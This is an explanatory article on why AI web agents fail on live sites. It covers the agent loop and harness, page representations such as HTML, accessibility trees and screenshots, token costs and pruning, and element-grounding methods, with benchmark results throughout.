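# Why AI web agents fail on live websites: finding the right element, reading complex pages and keeping track of long tasks

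## How an AI agent operates a web browser

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a web browser through connecting software. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through websites much as the person would, by clicking, typing, scrolling and reading. Programs can also reach a website through an API, a channel that the site's owner builds for other programs, but someone has to write a connection for each service, and many sites don't offer an API. An agent that can use the page itself could in principle use any site. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) set the goal of building a generalist agent that can handle sites it has never encountered.

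A user might ask an agent to book a refundable double room in Lisbon for 12 to 14 May, under 150 euros a night and rated 8 or higher, and to enter the details in a spreadsheet. In this example, the Lisbon task, the room must meet six conditions, the booking involves real money, and the spreadsheet is on a different site from the booking. Requests like this are common. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 200 long web tasks, drawn partly from the browsing histories of 248 paid participants, and 38 of them concern travel.

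### One step of the loop

The agent works in a loop. In each step, it gets a view of the page, picks an action, and gets a view of the page after that action. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes web agents in general this way, with the loop running until the agent judges the task complete.

The model operates the browser through a harness, the software that prepares the model's input and carries out its chosen actions. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) divides each step into four stages: the harness parses the model's reply into an action, executes that action on the page, collects feedback on the result, and presents the next observation to the model. A web agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Han entered one contest four times with the same model, reworking the harness between entries, and the score nearly doubled, though some of the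 rise may be luck because live sites vary from run to run.

When the agent in the Lisbon run opens a hotel site, the browser holds the page as a DOM (document object model), an internal tree of every element, including containers that visitors don't notice. The harness can give the model this tree as HTML text, a screenshot of the page, or the accessibility tree, which is a shorter tree made for screen readers that lists mainly the page's controls and text with their roles and names. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offered all three, and many later harnesses combine them. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) drew a numbered box around each clickable element in the screenshot and supplied the elements' text alongside it. The choice of view matters because real pages can have a thousand elements or more.

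For the hotel site's search form, an accessibility tree with numbered elements might look something like this:

```
12  textbox  "Where are you going?"
13  button   "Check-in date"
14  button   "Check-out date"
15  button   "Search"
```

The model receives this view together with the request and some record of the earlier steps. In most current designs, it first writes some brief reasoning ("the destination is empty, so fill that in") and then an action. *AMBER* (2026) distinguishes the reasoning, in which the model interprets the page and keeps track of intermediate goals, from the action, which is the only part that changes anything in the browser.

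Here the action could be `fill('12', 'Lisbon')`. Enomoto and colleagues' agents write strings of this form, and the harness runs them through Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code. Grounding means turning an intention such as "enter the destination" into a particular element or screen position. An agent does this by giving an element's number if it works from a numbered list, or pixel coordinates if it works from plain screenshots.

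After the agent types, the box contains "Lisbon", and a menu of suggestions may cover the date buttons. The harness captures the new view, and the next step begins. Some harnesses also describe the result in words. The harness in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the DOM before and after each action and returns a message about what changed, such as a new tab opening, or about a mismatch between the text in the box and what the agent typed. Such messages help with silent failures, where an action has no effect, or the wrong effect, and the model receives no error.

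An agent chooses from a short list of actions. The agent built by He and colleagues has seven: click, type into a box, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, and answer. Yang and colleagues allow thirteen, including hovering, dragging and switching tabs, plus a "done" action that ends the run and delivers the final reply. Without multiple tabs, which He and colleagues disabled for simplicity, the Lisbon task is awkward because the agent has to leave the hotel site to write in the spreadsheet.

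A run also ends when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of steps the agent may take. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) also lists execution errors and excessive repetition as reasons to stop a run. Enomoto and colleagues set the budget at 15 steps, as He and colleagues had two years earlier. By a rough count, the Lisbon task needs about 30 steps: about six for the search form, three for the filters, a few for each hotel worth opening, perhaps a dozen for the guest and payment details, and a handful for the spreadsheet.

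Step counts are not directly comparable between systems. In Yang and colleagues' harness, one step can hold several browser actions, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. In He and colleagues' harness, an action that raises an error uses up a step, and so does each attempt to correct it. A limit of fifteen steps therefore lets an agent do more in Yang and colleagues' newer system.

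### The formal model

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of making decisions without seeing everything. At step $t$ the website and browser are in some state $s_t$, which the agent cannot read. The agent has an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. In Enomoto and colleagues' version, lightly simplified,

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, h_t, o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1}).$$

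Here $I$ is the instruction and $h_t$ is the record of past observations and actions. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, which uses these to choose an action. The transition function $P$ describes how the browser and the site respond. The observation function $\Omega$ determines how much of the new state the agent sees, and in practice the harness mostly implements this function. When the run ends, a reward function scores it. In *AMBER* the reward is either 0 or 1.

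"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The next screen can depend on more than the current screen and the action, a distinction some papers blur. He et al. write $o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(o_t, a_t)$, as if the current screen and the action alone determined the next screen. *Beyond Domains* (2026) uses the same shorthand but acknowledges that it is an abstraction that leaves out hidden browser state, state on the site's servers, and delayed page updates. The shorthand is false on a hotel site, where two agents can click identical "Reserve" buttons on identical pages and only one gets a confirmation, because somebody else took the last room just before the other clicked.

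Zhou and colleagues define the transition between states as deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. This is reasonable for websites running on a researcher's own machine. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* instead draws the next state from a probability distribution, which seems to describe live websites better, since prices and availability can change while the model is still generating its reply.

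Because of partial observability, an agent can rarely act on the current view alone. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) describes an agent that has the current page, its own past actions and some extracted metadata, and must maintain beliefs about everything else. Halfway through the Lisbon task, the page may show a room at 139 euros but not its cancellation terms, which were two pages back or appear only at checkout. So the agent needs a record of its task state: the constraints, what it has found, what it has done and what remains. Harnesses supply only part of that record because old screenshots and page texts are large. He et al. kept the three most recent observations, along with the full history of the agent's thoughts and actions.

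The other reason is that the agent cannot see directly whether an action worked. If it clicks "14 May" and the calendar closes, the site may have registered the date or discarded the selection. The agent has to infer which happened from the next view, and sometimes that view looks the same either way.

The late reward makes this worse. Yang and colleagues evaluate success only after the whole run, using fixed rules or a judge model, a language model that decides whether the run succeeded. If the Lisbon agent picks 13 May instead of 12 May at its fourth step, it gets no penalty at the fifth. It may then compare hotels sensibly, fill in the remaining boxes correctly and enter the wrong stay in the spreadsheet.

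### Five places where a run can break

Following the loop around gives five points of failure, the first three within a single step and the last two over the whole run.

1. The view of the page can leave out or bury what the agent needs. The refund terms might be behind a small link, or thousands of lines down in the HTML.
2. The agent can pick the wrong element. It means to open the check-out calendar and clicks the check-in one.
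3. A correct decision can fail to take effect. The agent chooses the right button, but a cookie notice lying over the page absorbs the click.
4. Over many steps the agent can lose track of the task. By the fifth hotel it is still comparing prices and ratings, and "refundable" has dropped out.
5. The agent can misjudge when to stop. It reports a booking while the site is still waiting for payment, or it goes on searching long after finding a room that fits.

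These failures can be hard to tell apart by their results alone. Any of the first four could have caused a wrong date in the spreadsheet, and finding out which one happened requires checking the record of the run.

### Saved pages, self-hosted copies and live websites

How often each kind of failure shows up depends on where researchers test the agent.

The simplest way to test a web agent is on saved pages. In 2023 Deng and colleagues released *Mind2Web*, which contains 2,350 tasks that hired workers demonstrated on 137 real websites, with a snapshot of the page at every action. The agent gets the task, a snapshot and the previous actions, and has to predict which element to act on next and what to do with it. Every agent sees the same pages, so results are easy to compare, but the pages do not respond to what the agent does. He and colleagues objected that a recorded sequence reflects only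 one way of doing the task, so an agent that filters hotels by rating first loses marks if the worker filtered by price first. The recordings also omit some of what happens on real websites, because Deng and colleagues removed extraneous steps and trimmed actions such as closing a pop-up window so that tasks would start and end consistently.

Self-hosted copies of websites respond to an agent's actions. Zhou and colleagues' *WebArena*, also from 2023, runs working imitations of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system on the researcher's own machines, with 812 tasks. The researcher can reset everything to the same starting point after each run. The test can also inspect a site's database to check, for instance, whether an order exists, whatever route the agent took to place it. Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots)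 and unpredictable changes of content would have made comparisons over time unfair. Their best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, against 78.24% for people. Those figures are now out of date, but the controls that make a copy fair still remove much of what makes a live site hard.

*WebVoyager* (He et al., 2024) instead tests agents on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, including Booking and Google Flights. Agents had to handle floating ads, pop-ups and constant updates, but the benchmark excluded sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA. Using live sites also made grading harder. Only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable answer that could be listed in full. The rest had several possible correct answers or one that could change, such as a flight price. Human graders therefore reviewed the record of each run, and they judged that the GPT-4 version of the agent completed 59.1%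 of the tasks within the 15-step limit.

For the Lisbon task, saved pages can test whether an agent knows where to click next. On a self-hosted hotel site, the agent could complete the booking without charging anyone, and a script could check the dates in the database. Only a live site would test whether the agent copes with a room selling out partway through, but the booking there is real, so somebody has to pay for it or cancel it, and the task stops working after 12 May.

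By late 2026, agents do most short tasks well. In *AgentHeal* (2026), thirteen models averaged 89.4% on tasks with no obstacles, but 43.7% when the researchers added access barriers in a simulated setting. Agents also seem to do much worse on longer tasks. Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (2 December 2026) reports that the 27B model succeeds on 75.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a live-site benchmark, and perfectly completes 46.0% of the longer tasks in *Odysseys*. The two benchmarks grade differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of length. It is still unclear how well agents handle long tasks and whether anyone can depend on them.

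## How the page is shown to the agent, and why its size and structure matter

An agent can act only on what its view of the page contains, and every view in use leaves something out. Full HTML is slow and expensive for a model to read. Shorter views save tokens (the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and vendors charge for), but they drop material that the task may need. *Prune4Web* (2025) puts a modern page's DOM at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the upper figure being about the length of a short novel. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens.

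### What each view keeps and loses

Much of that text is not content that a visitor would read. On the results page of a hotel site, one small button might look like this in HTML:

```
<div class="card x9f" style="z-index:2">
  <h3>Hotel Alfama</h3>
  <span>€139</span>
  <button id="r-4471" class="btn btn-sm" aria-label="Reserve">
    <svg> ...drawing of a suitcase... </svg>
  </button>
</div>
```

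Raw HTML keeps the nesting of elements, so the model can tell that this button reserves Hotel Alfama and not the hotel below it. Google's advice to site owners, web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, makes the same point about a "Buy Now" button inside a product's container. HTML also includes link addresses, class names and sometimes styling such as `z-index`, which helps determine which of two overlapping elements is on top. But it doesn't show how the rendered page looks, so a model would have to work out from the styling where the button appears on the screen.

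Pruned HTML is the page's HTML with parts cut out. A simple program can delete scripts and metadata. More elaborate methods score each element against the task and keep the top 50 or 100, or pass the whole page to a second language model that picks the relevant parts. All of these methods select what to keep before the agent has read the page, so they may remove something it needs.

The accessibility tree would reduce the card to a heading, a price and `button "Reserve"`. *Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a widely used library, builds this view. BrowserGym requests the tree from Chrome, drops entries with no accessible content and numbers the rest. It also removes containers that have no properties of their own, which can flatten a page of twenty hotels into one long list. The model then has to infer from the order which "Reserve" goes with which price. *Region4Web* keeps a container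 if at least two of its branches hold something visible. Even an intact tree may not match the layout on screen, and *A11y-Compressor* (2026) attributes the loss of spatial relationships to that mismatch.

A screenshot preserves the page's layout, colours and pictures, and shows which element is on top when elements overlap. It usually covers only the part of the page inside the browser window. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before choosing a button further down, while a text view may already list that button.

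### Structures that drop out of view

Some parts of a page cause trouble because of how developers built them, whatever the page's length.

An iframe is a separate page embedded in the main one. It has its own DOM, so the outer page's HTML contains only the frame's address, and the harness has to collect the inner page separately and insert it in the right place. If the frame comes from another site, the browser stops scripts on the outer page from reading it. Hotel sites often take card details in an iframe supplied by a payment company. An agent whose harness doesn't collect the inner page gets a checkout page with no card fields. Even when the fields appear, clicks inside iframes can fail.

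Shadow DOM is a private subtree that a component, such as a date picker, keeps apart from the rest of the document. An ordinary dump of the page's HTML omits it, but the browser merges it into the accessibility tree, as Currents' *Building the Eyes of an AI Agent* explains. In *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance*, Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi (2026) tested a web-testing agent on 176 scenarios in four business applications, and 7% still failed. The paper attributes 23% of those failures, or about three cases, to shadow DOM and iframes, and adds that workarounds exist but had not been built into the agent.

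A canvas is a rectangle that a script paints on. It often gives the agent no elements to collect, because the browser stores the pixels without any record of the bars, cells or buttons they depict. If the spreadsheet in the Lisbon task paints its grid this way, cell B4 may be missing from both the HTML and the tree. *What Browser Agents See Before They Think*, a newsletter from TinyFish, a vendor in this market, says that charts, custom editors and games can be missing from the tree entirely, and that Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which connects models to browsers, has a vision mode for such pages.

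Custom controls can also be missing from the tree, even when they are ordinary elements. In *I Let an AI Agent Use My Browser Tool Unsupervised*, the developer wshoffner describes an agent that needed to click a line number in a code editor. The line numbers were generic containers with no declared role, so the tree did not list them. The agent could see the number in a screenshot and estimated its coordinates, but the tool rejected the click because it accepted only element ids.

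Long lists often load as the visitor scrolls. The twentieth hotel in a list may not exist in the DOM until the eighteenth is on screen, and some lists also delete rows that have scrolled away, so even the full HTML can be missing rows. The agent has to realise that there are more and scroll to them, which it may not do. In the experiment on a cloned news site in *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), agents never scrolled past two screenfuls. Pasupuleti and colleagues report 78–85% success on a group of harder scenarios that includes such lists, against 93% overall. They count a scenario as a success when 80% of its steps work.

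Content that appears on hover creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. For example, the refund terms might be in a tooltip beside the price. Some sites keep the tooltip's text in the HTML and hide it with styling, so a model reading raw HTML could find it. Other sites create the text only when the pointer moves over the right spot, so no view of the page contains it until the agent hovers there.

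Overlays, such as cookie notices and dialog boxes, are easy to miss in text, though a screenshot shows them clearly. HTML and the accessibility tree list a notice and the buttons beneath it in the same way, sometimes far apart. TinyFish cites a bug report in which Playwright MCP's snapshots include elements behind open dialogs. A model reading such a list has no obvious reason to dismiss the dialog first.

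Developers can attach ARIA attributes to an element to tell screen readers its role, name and state. Without the `aria-label` on the suitcase button above, for example, the tree would contain a button with no name. *Region4Web* partly fills this gap by adding the address of any link or image that has no name. If the developer hasn't marked whether a menu is open, an agent that relies on the tree also can't tell whether its last click worked.

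A wrong label may be worse for an agent than no label. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, reports tests in which the web consultancy Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. The page was built to mislead, so this result shows that a bad label can steer an agent every time, but not how often real sites have one. Merj is also promoting its own method for monitoring agents on clients' sites, so it has an interest in failures that site owners can't see. It began the work in November 2025, and Zecchini warns that a scenario that failed in December may pass now.

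Labels may get worse. OpenAI has told site owners that its Atlas browser uses ARIA labels to interpret pages. Roselli (2025), an accessibility specialist, warns in response in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* that owners will stuff labels with text meant for agents or get them wrong. TinyFish also cites 2026 figures from the accessibility organisation WebAIM showing that use of ARIA rose 27% in a year and that pages with ARIA averaged more errors than pages without it. ARIA doesn't necessarily cause the errors, since complicated pages probably have more of both.

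### Does a shorter page help?

Researchers first shrank pages because models could not take in a whole page. In 2023, Deng and colleagues used a small model to rank a page's elements and gave only the best candidates to the main model. Context windows, the amount of text a model can accept at once, have since grown to a million tokens in some models. The reasons now given for shrinking pages are that irrelevant text makes the model reason worse and that longer pages cost more to process.

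In April 2026 Enomoto and colleagues, at the Japanese company NEC, tested whether the shorter view still gives better results. They ran 330 WorkArena tasks, made up of 33 types with ten variations each, under the 15-step limit. With GPT-5.1, the accessibility tree came to an average of 6,720 input tokens per step, the tree plus a screenshot to 7,446, and HTML to 56,653. These are the percentages of tasks completed for some of the models:

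| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree + screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7 | 32.1 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7 | 38.8 | no image input |
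| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

So the distraction argument holds for the weaker models but not for the stronger ones. gpt-oss-20b finished about 9 points behind GPT-5.1 on the tree and 46 points behind on HTML, so a benchmark that gives every model the same view can make two models look close or far apart depending on the view it uses. Extra reasoning also made the longer HTML view more useful, as GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points from HTML at low effort and 17.5 at high effort.

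The HTML came with tags and the tree came as an indented list, so the models might have been reacting to the format. Enomoto and colleagues reran four models with both views in the same format, and the direction of the difference between the views held each time. But Gemini's gain from HTML fell from 11.2 points in the main test to 2.7 when both views were indented, so some of HTML's advantage for that model seems to come from the tags themselves.

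Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that raised an error in the browser library to find out why the views differed. Two kinds of error stood out. In "not found" errors, the model names an element id that doesn't exist on the page. These rose sharply when gpt-oss-20b was given HTML but stayed nearly flat for GPT-5.1. Gemini made many more of them with a small thinking budget but not with a large one. In "intercepted" errors, the agent clicks a real element, but another element on top of it receives the click. These fell for every model under HTML, especially the stronger ones. The HTML included `z-index` values, and the researchers suspect that strong models used them to work out which elements were covered.

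That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the values. A screenshot also shows which elements cover others, but adding one used about 700 more tokens and raised GPT-5.1's score by only 3.9 points, so overlap is probably not the full explanation. The count also omits clicks on valid but wrong elements, because they raise no error.

HTML helped with filtering lists, sorting lists and reading charts, and tended to hurt with filling in forms, searching a knowledge base and ordering from a catalogue. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, filtering accounted for 11.8 of the 14.6 points gained overall, or about 39 more successes out of 60 filter tasks. For gpt-oss-20b, catalogue orders accounted for 11.2 of the 18.8 points lost overall. (The breakdown for Qwen3-VL-235B can't be right as printed, because it shows the model losing 33.6 points on catalogue tasks, which make up only 27.3%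 of the benchmark.) If Sonnet's improvement comes mostly from one kind of list on one company's platform, it could be much smaller on a hotel site. Enomoto and colleagues say they have not verified the results on other websites. They did not use live public sites, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Evidence from other pages is thin but fits the idea that HTML hurts performance because of its length. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes a wiki, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. Small open models did about equally well on these sites with HTML and with the tree. Qwen-3 4B Thinking, for instance, completed 29.2% of tasks with HTML and 28.8% with the tree. The pages are probably shorter than ServiceNow's, which would explain why HTML hurt these models so little.

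### The token bill for a long run

Cost is now the stronger argument for short pages. At NEC's averages of 6,720 input tokens per step for the accessibility tree and 56,653 for HTML, a 30-step run like the Lisbon task needs about 202,000 input tokens with the tree and about 1.7 million with HTML. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the input costs 20 cents with the tree and $1.70 with HTML.

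Those totals are for a model that gets only the current page at each step. Enomoto and colleagues also tried adding earlier pages, using the tree throughout. They compared giving the model no past pages, the last four, and the last nine. The nine were supplied either in full or as differences, meaning only the text that had changed since the step before. GPT-5.1 at high effort rose from 55.8% to 58.8% with each of the three kinds of history. Gemini on its small thinking budget gained most, rising from 28.5% to 39.4% with nine full pages and to 33.3% with differences. o3-mini did better with differences (46.1%) than with full pages (43.3%). Agents with some history tended to repeat their previous action less often, which may be why it helped. Using differences instead of full pages cut the average input from 39,011 tokens per step to 13,670.

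Over 30 steps the savings grow, because the agent spends more of the run with nine earlier pages behind it. If a page takes $T$ tokens and the harness resends the last $k$ pages at each of $n$ steps, with $n$ larger than $k$, the total is

$$T\left(n(k+1) - \frac{k(k+1)}{2}\right).$$

For $n = 30$ and $k = 9$, the model reads 255 pages' worth of text instead of 30. The estimate below for differences assumes that each difference is about a fifth the size of a full tree, based on NEC's averages.

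| What the model gets at each step | Input tokens over 30 steps |
|---|---|
| Tree | 202,000 |
| Tree + screenshot | 223,000 |
| Tree + nine past trees as differences | about 530,000 |
| HTML | 1,700,000 |
| Tree + nine past trees in full | 1,714,000 |
| HTML + nine past pages in full | 14,400,000 |

The full HTML of the current page takes up about as much of an agent's input as nine old trees, but it raised GPT-5.1's score at high effort by 17.5 points, compared with 3 for the trees. NEC did not test HTML and history together, and its tasks ended by step 15, so the value of old pages in a 30-step run is unknown.

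Pruning tries to get the benefit of HTML without the bill. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, followed up in May with a comparison of 11 ways of preparing the page, including full HTML and random selection as baselines. They took steps from successful runs, deleted pieces of the page and checked whether the agent then failed. From this they worked out, for each step, a smallest set of pieces whose removal breaks the task. It averaged 1.93 pieces on WorkArena and 1.50 on WebLinx, a benchmark drawn from many websites. They then scored a pruning method by its coverage, the share of cases in which it keeps the entire set:

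$$\text{coverage}(R) = \frac{\text{cases where } X \subseteq R(H)}{\text{all cases}}$$

Here $H$ is the full page, $R(H)$ is what remains after pruning, and $X$ is the small set that the agent needs. Coverage closely tracked the agents' success. Computing it for all of WorkArena took under an hour, while running the agents took 232 hours.

Pruning is difficult because it requires knowing which two pieces, out of tens of thousands of tokens, the agent needs. Removing all text cut coverage by 59.5% on WebLinx but by only 30.5% on WorkArena, where attributes such as `value` and `id` mattered more. A rule tuned to one site can therefore delete what an agent needs on another. Asking a language model to choose the pieces works better than simple keyword matching, but the slowest such method took 106 seconds per WorkArena page, longer than an entire step took without pruning.

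The best compromise was a small program that an automated search had tuned to each benchmark. On WorkArena, it cut the page to about a fifth of its original size and the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds with Qwen3.5-122B, while keeping 84% of the original success rate. A 30-step run would take about 15 minutes instead of 33, but the agent would fail roughly one in six of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A developer might accept that for a price-comparison tool, but probably not for one that makes paid bookings.

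Pruning the already compact tree also has mixed results. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), rule-based pruning reduced token use in all six combinations of agent design and model, but success rose in three and fell slightly in the other three. How much of the tree an agent can do without also depends on the task. In *FocusAgent* (2025), a model trimmed WorkArena's trees by around 80% on sorting tasks, where the long table was unnecessary, but by only about 20% on filtering tasks.

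Another way to save tokens is to let the agent fetch text only when it needs it. According to TinyFish, the Playwright team ran the same task through two of its tools. One put the full tree into the model's input at every step and used about 114,000 tokens. The other saved each snapshot to disk, let the agent read the parts it wanted, and used about 27,000. The full snapshot remains available with the second tool, but the agent has to know what to look for.

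### Text against screenshots

Screenshots can show canvas widgets and unlabelled controls that are missing from text, but small models did not do better with them in Ishmam and Marino's tests. Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 24.3% of tasks with HTML, 23.0% with the accessibility tree and 0.6% with plain screenshots, while people completed 97.1%. Drawing numbered marks on the screenshot helped, but the score then ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the site's design, a much wider spread than with text. An older layout could make the agent fail on the same content. The models tested had 8 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the result doesn't establish a limit on screenshot agents in general.

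In a study from Berkeley and Michigan that TinyFish summarises, restricting a computer-use agent to the keyboard lowered its success from 78% to 42%. TinyFish attributes this drop to the agent relying on a page's structure instead of its appearance. But the restriction also took away the mouse, so the result can't separate the effect of changing what the agent could perceive from the effect of limiting what it could do.

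Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent combines screenshots with the DOM and the accessibility tree. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that works from the accessibility tree and uses screenshots selectively. This agent solved about 85% of the 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. Better tools and prompts also contributed to that result.

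The benchmark *OS-Omni* (November 2026) uses only screenshots for its main results. Its tasks move between desktop programs, phones and websites, which can all provide screenshots but don't all provide clean structural data.

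## How the agent picks the element to act on

The view that an agent gets of a page also settles how it can refer to the things on it. Say the Lisbon agent has read the results page and wants to reserve a room at Hotel Alfama. A person would understand "click Reserve for Hotel Alfama", but the browser needs one particular element or one point on the screen. Agents supply it in three ways, and for this button the model's output might look like any of these:

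```
click('47')         element 47 in a text list
click [31]          mark 31 on a screenshot
click(1184, 612)    a point, in pixels from the top left corner
```

### Ids, marks and coordinates

To ground by id, the model finds a line such as `47 button "Reserve"` in the harness's numbered text list and writes the number. The harness looks up 47 in its table of elements and has the browser click that element, usually at its centre. The model doesn't have to give a position, so a tiny icon is no harder to click than a wide button. But this works only if the list includes the element and describes it well enough for the model to recognise it.

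Phone apps have a similar tree for screen readers, but their controls often lack a usable description. Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted the text descriptions that Android developers attach to icons and other controls. In Rico, a collection of app screens from 2017, only 17.74% of the elements that needed a description had one. In AndroidControl, a collection from 2024, 57.27% did. Input controls had the lowest shares, 2.20% in Rico and 27.21% in AndroidControl. The collections cover different apps, so the difference doesn't show that labelling improved. Websites may be better or worse. A model that picks from a list of such elements would have to guess what many of them do.

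The second method, Set-of-Mark, puts the numbers on the picture, as He and colleagues' agent does. A script in the page finds the elements a visitor could click or type into and gets the rectangle each one occupies from the browser, which the harness uses to draw the numbered boxes. The model returns a mark's number, and the harness looks up the element as before.

The picture restores the layout, so the model can tell which "Reserve" sits beside Hotel Alfama's name. But the script can mark only elements it recognises as clickable, so a bar in a canvas chart gets no mark. Marks can also overlap or be misread on crowded pages. A two-month hotel calendar has about sixty dates, each with a mark beside its own number, and a model could easily mistake mark 14 for the 14th.

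With pixel coordinates, the model gets a plain screenshot and returns a horizontal and a vertical position. The harness converts these to the browser's scale, which can introduce errors, and clicks there. The browser delivers the click to whichever element is on top at that point. This works for canvases and unlabelled icons because it doesn't require a list of elements, but the model has to be accurate to within the size of the target.

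None of the three methods is clearly the best. Han reproduces a leaderboard from WebRetriever, a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. The leaderboard covers tasks in which the agent must find an answer on the site. Three agents that ran on GPT-4o and picked from the page's elements completed 6%, 9% and 11% of these tasks. Agents that used coordinates ranged from 8%, for the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5, to 47%, for Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's computer-use software. Most of that range probably comes from differences between the models, since the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16% with the same kind of software.

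### When a click counts as a hit

Tests of coordinate grounding use a simple rule. An element's bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. If the box runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$ across the screen and from $y_1$ to $y_2$ down it, the point $(x, y)$ is a hit when

$$x_1 \le x \le x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad y_1 \le y \le y_2.$$

Suppose the "Reserve" button is 160 pixels wide and 48 high. If a model aims for the centre but clicks 12 pixels too far right and 9 too high, it still hits the button, because the click can be off by up to 80 pixels horizontally and 24 vertically. The same error would miss a 16-pixel-square information icon that opens the refund terms, because there the click can be off by only 8 pixels horizontally or vertically.

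A rough model shows how fast the odds change with accuracy. If the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, centred on zero and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of hitting a target of width $w$ and height $h$ is

$$P(\text{hit}) = \left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ at 6 pixels, the model practically always hits the button but hits the icon only about 67% of the time. With $\sigma$ at 3 pixels, it hits the icon about 98% of the time. A modest gain in precision can therefore raise a score on small targets a great deal and leave a score on large ones where it was.

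Shrinking a screenshot also makes targets harder to hit. If the harness shrinks a 3,840-pixel-wide screen to a 1,280-pixel-wide image, the 16-pixel icon becomes about 5 pixels across, and a one-pixel error in the image becomes three pixels on the screen. Strong models can be very precise when the scale is right. On one live page, Han found that Claude Opus 4.6 landed within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets, which is close enough to hit the icon.

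The bounding box only approximates the area a visitor can click. On many forms, clicking the words "free cancellation" ticks the checkbox next to them, but a test that accepts only clicks on the checkbox would count this as a miss. The test can also count a click that does nothing as a hit, such as one in a blank corner of the bounding box around a link that wraps over two lines.

### Ways of picking the wrong element

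The most familiar mistake is selecting an element next to the intended one. Calendar cells touch, so an agent that aims for 14 May and misses will probably select 13 or 21 May, and the site will accept either. Agents that use coordinates are the most prone to this. Agents that work from text can similarly confuse labels that are nearly the same, such as "Check-in date" and "Check-out date".

Precision doesn't help in choosing between identical buttons, such as the twenty "Reserve" buttons in a flattened list of hotels. The model has to work out which button belongs to which hotel, and if it can't, it may take the first one.

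An agent can also click the right kind of button in the wrong row. Hotel Alfama's own page might offer the same double room at 119 euros without refunds, at 139 euros with free cancellation, and at 158 euros with breakfast. The agent intends to select the 139-euro rate but clicks the button for the 119-euro one. The next page shows the correct hotel, dates and room type at a lower price, so nothing prompts the agent to go back, and the user discovers the mistake when they try to cancel and can't get a refund.

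Finally, a model can name an element that doesn't exist, such as an id from an earlier page or a "Refund policy" link that the site never had. This is the easiest mistake to catch, because the harness can return an error when it can't find the element. The other mistakes all produce valid clicks, so they raise no error. A model that clicks by coordinates never gets a "not found" error, because every point on the screen has something under it, even if it's only the background.

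### How models learned to point

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent called SeeAct. GPT-4V described the next action in words, and the agent then matched the description to a candidate element from the page's HTML, a step called grounding. The agent did much better when a person did the matching than when software did, so GPT-4V was often describing the right action when the software failed to find the right element.

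Other researchers trained models specifically to locate elements on a screen, often by showing them many screenshots, each with a description of an element and its position. Han credits SeeClick, an early model of this kind, with showing that better grounding makes screenshot agents better. Its makers also built ScreenSpot, which LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot* describes as a set of over 1,200 instructions on phone, desktop and web screens. The model receives a screenshot with each instruction and has to return the right point.

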